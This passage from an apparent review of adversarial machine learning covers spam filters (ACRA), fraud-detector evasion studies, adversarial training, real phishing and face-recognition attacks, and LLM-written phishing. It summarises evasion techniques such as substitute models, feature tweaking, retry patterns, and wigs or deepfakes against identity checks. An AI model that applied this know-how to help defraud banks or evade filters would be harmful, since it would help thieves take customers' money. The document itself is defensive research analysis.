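(0.25 × 20 + 1) / 2 = 3 for the "thesis" version.

The filter blocks the first and accepts the second. An unaware filter computes odds of 0.5 for both and accepts them.

An owner who replaced the uncertain beliefs with their averages, 30% and 40%, would conclude that every spammer adds "meeting". The odds would then be 10.5 for the "meeting" version and 0.5 for the "thesis" version, which lead to the same decisions as ACRA's. The uncertainty changes a decision only when it moves the odds across the threshold. If the payoff for blocking a legitimate message were −2, the threshold would be 1.5, and ACRA would also block the "thesis" version, while the owner who used averages would let it through.

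### Beliefs about beliefs

The hardest part to estimate is p_a, because what the spammer expects the filter to do depends on what he thinks its owner expects of him, which depends on what he thinks the owner believes about his expectations, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues recommend stopping at the level where the owner has no more information and using a vague distribution there.

In their experiments they stop almost at once. They centre the spammer's p_a on the probability that the altered message is spam, as estimated by an owner who knows about the attacks, and add some spread. This is convenient, but it confuses the probability that a message is spam with the probability that the filter blocks it. With an odds threshold of 4, the filter always accepts a message that is 75% likely to be spam, since its odds are only 3. The simulated spammer still expects the filter to block that message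 about 75% of the time, so it may reject a disguise that would have worked. A real spammer could avoid this mistake by testing messages against the filter.

### The spam tests

Naveiro and colleagues tested ACRA on the 4,601 Spambase emails, using 100 random splits with three-quarters of the emails for training and the rest for testing. In one setting, spammers could add one word, and a correct decision was worth 1 and an error 0. ACRA classified 91.9% of the altered test mail correctly, missing 17.7% of the spam and blocking 1.9% of the legitimate mail. The naive Bayes filter, which ignores the attacker, got 76.1% right and missed half the spam.

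The paper's table gives the unaware filter's false positive rate as 0.680 instead of 0.068, the same error that appears in the group's later survey. Another test in the paper, on the same emails, gives 0.066.

That other test allowed two added words and used two more collections.

| Collection | Filter | Accuracy | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | ACRA | 0.904 | 3.7% | 18.7% |
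| Spambase | Unaware | 0.724 | 6.6% | 60.1% |
| Enron-Spam | ACRA | 0.824 | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| Enron-Spam | Unaware | 0.534 | 28.3% | 100% |
| Ling-Spam | ACRA | 0.958 | 3.9% | 5.7% |
| Ling-Spam | Unaware | 0.800 | 4.0% | 100% |

The attacked naive Bayes filter is a weak baseline on the last two collections, where it caught no spam. Accepting every message would have been 83% accurate on Ling-Spam and, judging from the printed error rates, about 75% accurate on Enron-Spam. ACRA was more accurate than that on both. On Enron-Spam the margin was about 8 percentage points, and ACRA blocked more than one in eight legitimate messages, which few people would tolerate.

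### A spammer made to order

The simulated spammer fits the owner's assumptions closely. He gains 5 from an accepted message, loses 5 from a blocked one and pays 0.5 per word. The owner's distributions for the gain and the loss are centred on 5 with a standard deviation of only 0.1, or 2%, and the distribution for the cost runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Both sides also assume the same number of added words. The owner is therefore nearly certain of the spammer's gain and loss, so the simulation does little to test a method meant to handle uncertainty.

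Naveiro and colleagues recognised this problem and varied the spammer's beliefs about being blocked, which they considered hardest to assess. They compared ACRA with a game-theoretic filter that treated those beliefs as known. When the spammer's beliefs were close to the assumed values, the two filters performed about equally well, though ACRA did worse if it allowed for too much uncertainty. When the beliefs were further away, ACRA was more accurate. Its accuracy stayed above 87% even when the researchers shifted the beliefs by amounts that did not follow the kind of distribution ACRA assumes.

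This is good evidence that a spread of possible beliefs is safer than a single guess, but much weaker evidence about spammers with different costs or methods. For instance, if a spammer swaps synonyms, a filter designed for added words can't trace the messages back to their originals.

### How can an attacked filter beat an unattacked one?

ACRA's 91.9% on altered mail is higher than the 88.6% that plain naive Bayes achieves on unaltered mail. Dalvi and colleagues had a similar result, with 93 missed spams against 94. This may be partly because allowing for an attacker works like a regulariser, a device that stops a model from fitting noise in its training data. Naveiro and colleagues mention this possibility but attribute most of the improvement to how easy the attack is. Adding a word takes so little effort compared with the gain that almost every simulated spammer alters his message. A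 message that looks like undisguised spam is therefore probably legitimate, and ACRA accepts it. The same reasoning removed the false positives in 2004.

It would be risky to rely on this with real mail. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a filter blocks any message whose odds of being spam are above 1. Before spammers alter anything, a certain kind of message makes up 8 of every 1,000 spam messages and 1 of every 1,000 legitimate ones. The unaware filter computes odds of 8 and blocks it. If ACRA's simulation finds that only 5% of spammers would leave such a message alone, and that none would use it as a disguise, the odds fall to 0.4 and ACRA accepts it. But if 20% of spammers actually leave it alone, the true odds are 1.6 and the filter should block it. In Graham-Cumming's sample from 2003–04, a fifth of spam messages used no tricks. Naveiro and colleagues compare ACRA on altered mail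 with naive Bayes on unaltered mail, so their results don't show how much worse ACRA does when spammers leave their messages unaltered.

An owner can deal with this by setting a minimum probability that an attacker sends an item unaltered. The filter would then lose some of the reduction in false positives, but it would no longer accept the crudest spam.

### The cost of considering every original

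For each message it receives, ACRA has to consider every possible original and simulate many spammers for each one. If the spammer can add one word, a Spambase message that contains 20 of the 54 listed words has 21 possible originals, counting the message itself. With 1,000 simulated spammers per original, each comparing every change he could make, the filter evaluates about 755,000 options. If the spammer can add up to two words, there are 211 possible originals and about 140 million evaluations. If he can add up to 20, he might have added any combination of the 20 words, so there are more than a million possible originals, and each needs its own simulations.

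Naveiro and colleagues reduce the work by checking a random sample of the originals and stopping as soon as the evidence for blocking is clear. With half the originals, the filter typically ran twice as fast, and accuracy in the one-word test fell only from 91.9% to 90.5%. With a tenth of them, accuracy fell to 84.1%, and the filter missed 37% of the spam. Using 16 processor cores made the calculation almost five times faster. The two-word results in the table come from the half-size sample. The number of originals still grows just as quickly, so the method is suited to defending against attackers with few options.

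### Beyond naive Bayes

ACRA also needs a generative model, but many of the best classifiers estimate P(+|x) directly. Gallego and colleagues removed this restriction in 2020, in a paper that *Statistical Science* published in 2024. They average the classifier's answer over the possible originals:

P(+ | received x′) = Σ P(+|x) × P(x | received x′),

where P(x | received x′) is the probability that x was the original.

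To estimate this, the filter draws an item from the data, simulates an attacker who may alter it, and keeps the original if the result matches x′ or comes close. After enough matches, it averages the classifier's probabilities for the originals it kept. This method, called approximate Bayesian computation, requires only a way to simulate attacks, not a formula for how likely each one is. But matches become rare as the number of features grows. If one simulated item in 10,000 is close to x′, the filter needs a million simulations to collect 100 originals, and it must repeat this for every item it receives.

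They tried the approach on their malware classifier, whose accuracy had fallen from 69% to 42% when the attacker could change four features. When the attacker changed one feature, the unaware classifier got 52% of programs right and the aware version got 66%, compared with 68% for unaltered programs. (The paper's figures for the same conditions differ by about a point between tests.) The aware version recovered 14 of the 16 percentage points lost, but a third of its answers were still wrong because the classifier was not very accurate even without an attack.

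For larger problems, Gallego and colleagues move the simulation into training, so that the classifier can decide about each new item at its normal speed. They demonstrate this on images of handwritten digits, but the attacker in that example alters images of every digit. No class is left unchanged, as innocent mail would be. The attack therefore isn't an integrity violation by their own definition, and the example provides little evidence of how well the method would keep legitimate messages from being blocked.

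### Training for the worst case

Simulating attacks during training brings the method close to adversarial training, the best-known defence for neural networks. During adversarial training, a program repeatedly looks for the most damaging permitted version of each training item and then adjusts the model to classify that version correctly. In symbols, it chooses the model's parameters θ to

minimise Σ max loss(θ, x′, y),

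where the maximum is over every x′ that the attacker could make from x. For an integrity violation, only the malicious items would have alternatives. The owner needs no forecast of the attacker's payoffs or beliefs, only a limit on what he can change.

The "meeting" and "thesis" example shows how much this reduces the owner's payoff. With 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages and the same payoffs, the owner gains 2 for each spam message blocked and loses 8 for each legitimate one blocked, compared with accepting both versions.

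| Policy | If 75% of spammers add "meeting" | If they all add "thesis" |
|---|---|---|
| Block only the "meeting" version | 2 × 16 − 8 × 2 = +16 | 2 × 1 − 8 × 2 = −14 |
| Block both versions | 2 × 22 − 8 × 4 = +12 | 2 × 22 − 8 × 4 = +12 |

ACRA chooses the first policy, which is better by 4 if the forecast is right. An owner who plans for the worst case chooses the second, which is better by 26 if the spammers change their habits. By this calculation, the first policy is better as long as more than 65% of spammers add "meeting". A fixed filter gives spammers time to discover that it accepts "thesis", so an owner who can't update the filter quickly has a good reason to prefer the second policy.

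Worst-case training has its own weak point, which is the list of changes the attacker may make. If the list is too short, the classifier is unprepared for the changes left out, and if it is too long, the classifier gives up accuracy to guard against changes that nobody could make or that would ruin the item for the attacker. ACRA can treat a change the attacker would rather avoid as unlikely, whereas basic adversarial training must either allow it or rule it out.

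### Combining the two approaches

In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) describe both approaches with the same mathematics. They represent the attacker as a "channel", a probability distribution over the altered items x′ that an original x may become. The owner can use the channel to infer the likely originals when an item arrives, or to prepare the model for likely attacks during training. Adversarial training is the limiting case in which the channel always produces a single attack and the owner uses a single estimate of the model's parameters. The framework also covers models that predict numbers and models that report how uncertain they are. The same researchers had shown in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) that such models are vulnerable too.

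They also explain that they moved away from the group's earlier sampling method because it scales poorly as the number of features grows. Working backwards at the time of use takes a lot of memory and computation too, since their simple version has to keep the whole training set available and compare every incoming item with all of it.

The table gives the accuracy of several networks on handwritten digits. The attacker knew the network fully and could move each image by a fixed total distance, in either one gradient step or 50 smaller ones.

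| Defence | Unaltered digits | One-step attack | 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 44% | 14% |
| Training on one-step attacks with random noise | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Working backwards at the time of use | 89% | 83% | 81% |

Arce and colleagues conclude that modelling uncertainty about the attacker makes a classifier more robust. Their comparison with adversarial training is weak, though, because they trained the comparison network only on one-step attacks, which are far from the worst case. In Hummel and colleagues' digit experiment, 20 small steps did much more damage than one large one. Arce and colleagues' own classifier, by contrast, used a mixture of attacks that included the multi-step kind used in the test.

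The third row is the most informative because its network differed from the adversarially trained one mainly in the random noise. The improvement from 14% to 67% is surprisingly large for such a small difference. Some of it may come from a problem with the baseline, which was also 9 percentage points worse than the undefended network on unaltered digits.

These tests measure accuracy and the quality of the predicted probabilities, but not the owner's payoffs. Arce and colleagues call decision-making a crucial next step. For a spam filter or a fraud detector, that means using the new probabilities in the kind of rule Dalvi and colleagues used in 2004, which weighs missing a malicious item against blocking an innocent one.

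## Since 2017: tests of evasion in fraud detection

Most tests of evasion in fraud detection still measure how many frauds get through, not how much money is lost. Counting suits spam filters, because the owner loses about the same from every spam message that gets through, but a bank loses as much from one missed fraud of $5,000 as from a hundred of $50.

### How fraud differs from spam

Fraud is much rarer than spam. About 0.1% of transactions were fraudulent in the card data used in *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* (Mead, Lewris and colleagues, 2018). Investigators can check only a small share of payments. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes an Amazon system that accounts for limits such as a maximum number of investigations or maximum fraud losses.

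A fraud detector also compares each payment with the customer's history. Its features may include the total sent in the past day, the average payment over 30 days and whether the customer has paid this recipient before. The fraudster can choose the amount, time and payee, but he can't change the customer's earlier payments and may not know about them. If the customer has already sent €800 that day, a €200 theft that the fraudster may consider cautious brings the daily total to €1,000.

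*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides a transaction's features into those the fraudster controls, those he knows but can't change, and those he doesn't know. It also points out that he doesn't need to make a payment look ordinary to a person, because investigators see only the few payments that the system flags. However, he may lose the use of the card each time an attempt is rejected.

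A fraudster finds out immediately whether a payment has gone through, but the bank may not learn that it was fraudulent until weeks later, for instance when the customer spots it on a statement and reports it. If the bank retrains its model before then, the model will learn to classify the newest successful frauds as legitimate, but waiting leaves its examples of fraud out of date. Lunghi and colleagues warn that updates may come too slowly to stop an attack. If fraud reports take 30 days to arrive, a fraudster who makes 100 attempts a day will have made 3,000 before the bank receives reports for the first day.

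### Learning from declined cards

In 2017, Frankie Zeager and colleagues at the University of Virginia treated card fraud as a repeated game. Their detector was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. According to the University of Virginia, the team identified the strategy that would get the most fraudulent transactions past the detector, assumed fraudsters would adopt it, and adapted the detector in anticipation. Mead and colleagues report that detectors retrained this way did better than one left unchanged.

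Mead and colleagues continued this work but measured the fraudster's takings in dollars. They had nearly 86 million anonymised transactions from a large financial institution. Their simulated fraudster buys a stolen card for $50 and then chooses between small purchases of $5 and large ones of $50. The card stops working when the detector declines a purchase, or after five purchases. Across 200 cards, the fraudster learns which choice earns the most at each stage through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to prefer those that bring the highest rewards.

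The fraudster soon found the best strategy against a fixed detector. He captured less of the available money when the researchers changed the detector's threshold after every 64 cards, and less still when they changed it after every 32 or 16. Changing it more often than that made little further difference.

A bank can change a threshold without waiting for new labels, so this could be a useful stopgap. But Mead and colleagues measured only what the fraudster gained, not the cost of wrongly declining more purchases. Their detector, which used three features, was also weak. Its AUC of 0.64 means that it scored a random fraud above a random legitimate purchase only 64% of the time.

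Lunghi and colleagues' attack, FRAUD-RLA, also uses reinforcement learning, but its fraudster sets several features at once and starts with no transaction data. The researchers tested it on artificial card payments, in which each feature describes the transaction, the customer's history or the history of the shop's payment terminal. The table gives the attack's success rate over the first 300 attempts and over the first 4,000.

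| What the fraudster can neither see nor set | Random forest: first 300 / first 4,000 | Neural network: first 300 / first 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% / 75% | 72% / 89% |
| Terminal history | 12% / 53% | 64% / 91% |
| Customer history | 32% / 74% | 79% / 92% |
| Both histories | 24% / 28% | 80% / 97% |

Before the attack, the two detectors missed 18% and 19% of frauds. In the most realistic case, shown in the last row, the fraudster got only slightly more past the random forest than before, but got nearly everything past the neural network.

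Learning to evade the classifier can also use up many stolen cards. When the fraudster controlled every feature, he failed in 255 of his first 300 attempts against the random forest. In Lunghi and colleagues' model, the bank blocks the card along with the transaction, so he might need 255 more cards.

The researchers also attacked detectors trained on real European card payments. The publisher of that dataset had disguised the features by mixing them mathematically, so nobody can tell whether they correspond to anything a fraudster could choose. The researchers therefore had to pick at random which features the fraudster controlled. When he controlled half the features and the other half were hidden from him, he succeeded in 89% of 4,000 attempts against a random forest.

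In all these tests, half of the transactions were fraudulent, which is far more than normal. The fraudster earned the same reward for every accepted payment, whether it was for €1 or €1,000, so the success rates don't show how much he could steal. According to *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), El-Awady had earlier used reinforcement learning to maximise a fraudster's revenue from a set of stolen cards.

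### Stealing from bank accounts

In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) added up the money involved in such attacks. They used about a million real transfers from one banking group, from 2012–13 and 2014–15. The bank had removed all known frauds from the data, so the researchers worked with its experts to create artificial ones.

The simulated fraudster has access to a customer's account and can see a month of past payments. He chooses the amount and time of each transfer, and the payee is always a new account. He first tests each transfer on a substitute detector and drops it if the substitute flags it. In the weakest version of the attack, he trains the substitute on older data and knows nothing about the bank's detector. In the strongest, he has an exact copy of the bank's detector. The bank's detector flags the most suspicious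 1% of transactions, which is about as many as its staff can inspect.

The researchers tried three plans, each with 1,600 intended thefts of a fixed amount: €2,500, €10,000 or €15,000. They describe the total amount as the same in all three, but it comes to €4 million, €16 million and €24 million. The table gives the results for thefts of €15,000, except for its first column of figures, which comes from a separate test on artificial frauds not designed to evade the detector.

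| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Evasive frauds missed, no knowledge of the detector | Stolen, no knowledge | Stolen, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 62% | €8.1m | €7.7m |
| XGBoost | 6% | 87% | €13.4m | €17.6m |
| Active learning (uses analysts' feedback) | 10% | 84% | €11.8m | €6.6m |
| Neural network | 13% | 88% | €14.0m | €18.2m |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98% | €16.2m | €23.2m |
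| BankSealer | 88% | 75% | €11.7m | €5.3m |

BankSealer, which was in use at the bank, missed 88% of even the ordinary frauds, because the researchers had to keep the bank's settings and couldn't tune it to their data. Its high evasion rate is therefore weak evidence of what the fraudster gained by disguising his thefts. The random forest provides better evidence, since it caught nearly all the ordinary frauds and missed most of the evasive ones.

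Partial knowledge of the detector made little difference. Against the neural network, for example, the fraudster evaded detection 88% of the time with no knowledge and 93% when he knew which features it used. With full knowledge, he evaded every detector every time.

A fraudster can evade detection more often and still steal less. Against BankSealer, a fraudster with no knowledge of the detector evaded it 95% of the time when he took €2,500 per transfer and 75% of the time when he took €15,000. He stole €2.1 million with the smaller transfers and €11.7 million with the larger ones. A detector that forces fraudsters to take small sums can therefore limit the loss even if it misses nearly all of their transfers.

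Fraudsters may also avoid detection by stealing less often. When the fraudster had full knowledge of BankSealer, his evasion rate for €15,000 transfers rose from 75% to 100%. But his takings fell to €5.3 million, because he attempted 22% of the planned thefts instead of 71%. The researchers had him make only transfers that he knew would pass. A fraudster who cared only about money would probably have risked some of the others, so the lower takings don't show that knowing more makes fraud less profitable.

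Multiplying the reported rates gives a larger loss than the one reported. In the €2,500 plan, the fraudster attempted 58.5% of the thefts against the random forest and 63% of those evaded it, which suggests a loss of €1.47 million. Carminati and colleagues report €0.65 million and don't explain the gap. Perhaps a detected theft ended the attack on that customer, or evasion was less common among the customers he attacked most often.

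The fraudster also took a considerable risk. In the €15,000 plan, when he had no knowledge of the detector, the random forest detected at least one theft from 68% of the victims. He also needed old bank records, which would be hard to get. Both datasets came from the same bank, and Carminati and colleagues acknowledge that banks can train better models on more data and update them regularly.

### Which fields can a fraudster change?

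Carminati and colleagues also tried standard gradient methods, which changed the detector's input features directly. Two of these methods evaded a neural network at least 98% of the time, but only 16% of the altered frauds got past a random forest. Even those that did may not correspond to any series of real transfers.

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, found that image-attack methods can fail on fraud data because they normally stop when a model's estimated probability of fraud falls below 50%. Fraud is rare, so banks often set a much lower threshold, and an altered payment may still be above it when the attack stops.

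Their main test used 1,000 German loan applications, treating the 300 that the lender had rejected as fraud. The model rejected any application with a risk score above 0.192. None of the three standard methods got an application through. Once the researchers gave them the real threshold, all three succeeded every time, even when impossible values and changes to fields such as age and credit history were ruled out. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's current account lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127. However, a lender might well check that field. The data were also much less unbalanced than card payment data, because 30% of the applications counted as fraud.

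Cartella and colleagues, who worked at Sony, also submitted 44 altered frauds to a real production system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original and automatically accepted 6, or 13.6%. With so few attempts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 27%. They kept all other details secret, including what kind of system it was and how much money the six frauds involved.

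*Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated attacks on the system that the online marketplace TaoBao uses to find fake purchases, which sellers arrange to make their products look popular. The attacker could only add activity to a buyer's record, such as extra items in a shopping basket. The detector's average precision, which measures how well it ranks fakes above real purchases, fell from nearly 90% to as low as 20%. After adversarial training, average precision stayed above 85.9% under every attack tested and remained near 90% on unaltered data. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) reports that similar training of fraud models prevented performance drops of about 30% under moderate attacks and reduced performance by less than 7% when there was no attack.

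In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested how much such results depend on which fields an attacker can change. They attacked neural networks trained on online card payments and on loans from Lending Club. The table gives the number of valid records for which the attack changed the model's decision, averaged over three runs.

| Rules for the attack | Card payments | Loans |
|---|---|---|
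| Change anything, then discard invalid records | 0 | 3.7 |
| Correct the main errors during the attack | 93.7 | 2,071.0 |
| Also change only fields the attacker could influence | 4.3 | 2,832.3 |

For card payments, the last rule removed almost all the successful attacks, probably because the model relied mainly on information that a fraudster can't alter. Loan applicants can influence more of the information that affects the decision, including their stated income and the amount they ask for. Restricting the attacker raised the count of successful attacks for loans because more of the altered records were valid. The attack changed about 2,830 decisions with or without the restriction, but without it only 73% of the altered records were valid.

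These counts include any changed decision, so some may come from good loan applications that the attack made look bad. The loan data concern missed repayments rather than fraud. Zeng and colleagues limited the size of each change relative to the normal spread of the data. They say future tests should use limits based on money and the attacker's costs.

### From missed frauds to money

*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same European card data as Lunghi and colleagues, with 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions, or 0.17%. Its logistic regression caught 92% of frauds before an attack and 56% after it. The share of its alerts that were real frauds fell from 17% to 11%. These figures imply that the number of false alarms hardly changed, as expected when only malicious items change.

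The example below applies these rates to a million transactions, 1,700 of them fraudulent. The dollar amounts are invented. Each missed fraud costs the bank $150, each alert costs $5 to review, and a review always stops a real fraud. In the last column, fraudsters can evade the detector only by halving the amount they take.

| | Before the attack | After the attack | After, with evasive thefts halved |
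|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 1,564 | 952 | 952 |
| Frauds missed | 136 | 748 | 748 |
| Lost to missed fraud | $20,400 | $112,200 | $66,300 |
| Reviewing false alarms | $38,180 | $38,180 | $38,180 |
| Reviewing real frauds | $7,820 | $4,760 | $4,760 |
| Total cost | $66,400 | $155,140 | $109,240 |

The attack raises the bank's costs by $88,740 if the stolen amounts stay the same, and by $42,840 if evasive fraudsters have to halve them. The detection rate is 56% in both cases. Without a detector, the bank would lose $255,000, so the detector is worth having even under attack. Before the attack, reviewing false alarms costs more than the missed fraud, which is why a bank can't just lower its threshold until it catches all fraud.

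The fall from 92% to 56% is doubtful as a forecast. In the altered fraud that Fok and colleagues print, the amount fell only from 19.73 to 17.53, while all 28 disguised features, which a fraudster couldn't set directly, moved by 2.2 units. The detection rate also stopped falling at 56%, however large the changes. This is strange for a logistic regression, because large enough changes in the right direction should get every fraud through. The computer may have rounded the probability of some frauds to exactly 1, which left the attack no gradient to follow.

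Even without an attacker, the detector that ranks payments best may not save the most money. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, compares detectors when analysts can review only a limited number of alerts. A detector that ignored amounts had a higher AUC than one that used all the features (0.994 compared with 0.941), but more of the money was lost with it (44.5% compared with 40.4%).

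### Few reports from banks

Of the researchers whose attacks are described here, only Mead and colleagues, Carminati and colleagues, and El-Awady measure the fraudster's success in money. The others count accepted frauds or measure how well the detector classifies or ranks them. Researchers who use public data may have little choice, because disguised features make it hard to tell what a theft would cost the fraudster or the bank.

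Banks have better data but seldom publish their results. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* describes confidentiality as a significant obstacle to research and finds few studies of attacks on fraud detectors. Publishing a successful attack might also help fraudsters, and Cartella and colleagues give this as their reason for withholding details of their production test.

*TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) provides rare evidence of how fraudsters behave outside a simulation. It examined 2,880 payment histories, including labelled cases of evasion, in which people changed their cards, devices or timing to get past a bank's controls. In one group of mostly evasive histories, the next attempt after a rejection was at the same merchant 95.6% of the time, and the median wait was 4.8 minutes. Outside this group and the histories most similar to it, the figures were 70.7% and 22.8 hours.

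In one history, the person switched to another card after the first rejection, and changed both card and device after the second. The simulated fraudsters of Carminati and colleagues instead adjust the amount and time of a payment and work out in advance what will pass. Quick retries need much less knowledge, but they leave a pattern that a bank can detect without waiting weeks for a customer to complain. The group that this history comes from was chosen because evasion was very common in it, so slower and more careful fraudsters may be missing from these figures.

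## What attackers of working systems have been seen to do

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the attacks. Learning what criminals choose requires examining attempts on working systems, but public records of these are sparse. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They therefore examined a security company's logs.

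### A month of doubtful phishing pages

The company runs a detector of phishing pages, which imitate a well-known firm's website to steal passwords. Several image classifiers each handle one task, such as recognising logos or login forms, and the system combines their results into a single score. It blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends the uncertain ones to human analysts. Phishers can't query it directly. To get feedback, a phisher would have to subscribe to the product, open his own page and wait to see whether it was added to the blocklist.

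In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174. Two of the researchers looked through the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after viewing 4,600. The pages they discarded merely differed from the training data, for example by showing a company's new logo.

| Trick | Pages, out of 100 |
|---|---|
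| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Overlaid forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages used several tricks. Many of the tricks stop software from reading the company's name in its logo, an approach phishers have used for decades.

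This is good evidence that crude changes can cause problems for a commercial detector, but weaker evidence of how common such changes are. NIST correctly reports that the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain pages, but they had decided to stop at 100 and reached that number about halfway through the pages. If the other half was similar, the month's total would be about 200.

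The sample also leaves out the most successful disguises, because analysts never saw pages that the detector confidently accepted. An attacker who stops just past the threshold is more likely to land among the uncertain pages than one who keeps lowering the score until he runs out of permitted changes, as Biggio and colleagues advised. So the best optimised attacks could be missing from this sample even if some phishers were using them.

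It is also uncertain why a page looks the way it does. A blurred logo may be a disguise or just a bad copy. Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone computed gradients to make these pages, but admit that the only way to be sure would be to ask the phishers. In a 2023 talk about the study, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)." Even if none of the 100 pages came from an optimised attack, the true share among similar pages could be as high as about 3%.

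Accounts also differ on whether the pages got through. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) call the roughly 9,000 uncertain pages false negatives, but the original study reports only that they needed manual review. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has an entry on what appears to be the same case. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of that entry, other components of the system identified the phishing sites. The pages therefore seem to have evaded only one part of the detector.

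Yuan and colleagues also tested whether such pages still fool people. They used 28 of the 100 pages, and participants recognised these as phishing more easily than ordinary phishing pages. A disguise that helps evade the classifier can therefore lose victims, a trade-off that is part of Dalvi and colleagues' model but is rarely observed in real attacks. However, of four kinds of disguise that Yuan and colleagues made themselves, three fooled people about as well as unaltered phishing pages did. Only the pages with added typos were clearly easier to spot. All 470 participants knew that the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than usual.

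### Wigs, masks and deepfakes

Criminals have also attacked face-recognition checks that control access to money. ID.me verified identities for several US state agencies that paid unemployment benefits during the pandemic. According to NIST, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or presented images or videos of someone else.

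That figure counts only the attempts that ID.me noticed. Nobody knows how many others succeeded, so the false negative rate is unknown. In 2022, federal prosecutors said that a New Jersey man had got fake driver's licences verified through ID.me by using various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. NIST doesn't say how much of the money depended on the wigs.

MITRE puts the largest loss in ATLAS's face-recognition cases at more than $77 million. It describes the victim only as a foreign tax authority, but the attack was probably in China. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, explain that the attackers stole photographs of other people, used deepfakes to make them respond like live faces, and submitted invoices under the stolen identities. They argue that the tax office made itself needlessly vulnerable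 by relying on face recognition, and that registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key would have been safer.

These attackers imitated a person the classifier would accept, without needing to know how it worked. They used a wig or software probably written for another purpose.

### Demonstrations against malware and mail filters

NIST cites ATLAS cases on malware and mail filters, which it describes as demonstrations by researchers that did not result in attacks in the wild.

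In 2019, two researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber found one method that got many different pieces of malware past Cylance's antivirus product. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that it worked on all of the top ten malware for May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Raff and colleagues call the method a rediscovery of the good-word attack on spam filters. They explain that the researchers could find it because antivirus companies sell to home users, so anyone can buy the product and take it apart.

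CERT/CC, which publishes warnings about software flaws, noted that unsophisticated attackers could use the method. Cylance began automatically sending out a patch in July 2019, but CERT/CC was unsure whether it stopped similar tricks.

In the Proofpoint case, researchers trained a substitute for an email filter. Raff and colleagues point out that the attack left several other parts of Proofpoint's detection system untouched, so customers still had some protection. In another ATLAS case, which PromptRiskDB reprints, researchers used a substitute model's gradients to disguise malware, and most of the altered files then evaded the real antimalware model. Optimised attacks can therefore work outside purely academic tests.

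A demonstration shows that an attack was possible on a certain date, but not how often criminals tried it. If the company fixes the flaw quickly, the published success rate may never apply to much real malware. Raff and colleagues review eight well-known cases of attacks on AI, and the Chinese tax fraud is the only one in which criminals took money. However, they excluded attacks that people carried out by hand, so their list can't show how common simple methods are.

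### What language models change for spam and phishing

A language model can rewrite spam in less spam-like language within seconds, work that Graham had expected most spammers to avoid. In Dalvi and colleagues' terms, the cost of replacing a word has fallen almost to zero, and the spammer is no longer limited to synonyms.

Filters and readers used to be able to recognize phishing emails by their bad grammar, misspellings and odd formatting. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) argues that AI tools have made these emails much harder to detect. The mistakes, like a missing author's name in a malicious PDF, were useful clues only while attackers were careless.

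Better wording helps a spammer less when the filter also measures things that wording doesn't change, such as the sender's history, the website behind a link or the speed at which an account sends messages. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences as a series of layers. One looks for automation, the next checks whether an account is fake or stolen, and another looks for unusual behaviour. Classifiers that judge the content come last. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer caught him, so he doesn't know whether to change his wording, his account or his timing.

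To measure how AI writing affects phishing's success at getting past its filter, a mail provider would have to compare the share of AI-written phishing that gets through with the share of other phishing that gets through in the same weeks. Researchers can generate their own messages to compare detectors, as in the 2025 paper, but the results may not apply to real phishing because criminals may write different prompts and send their messages differently.

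The share of AI-written messages in the mail a filter blocks can be a misleading guide to their share of the mail that gets through. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 phishing messages, 20,000 of them written by AI, and its filter catches 99% of the ordinary ones and 95% of the AI-written ones. AI-written messages then make up 19% of the blocked phishing, almost the same as their share of all phishing. But they make up 1,000 of the 1,800 messages that get through, or 56%. The filter still catches 98.2% of all phishing, although it misses nearly twice as many messages as it would if it caught 99% of both kinds.

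Microsoft (2026) reports that phishers put invisible characters inside ordinary-looking text in real emails, which requires no language model. Matches for a signature designed to detect this trick rose sharply on 9 February 2026 and stayed high on weekdays for about three months. Graham-Cumming's 2003 collection included much the same idea.

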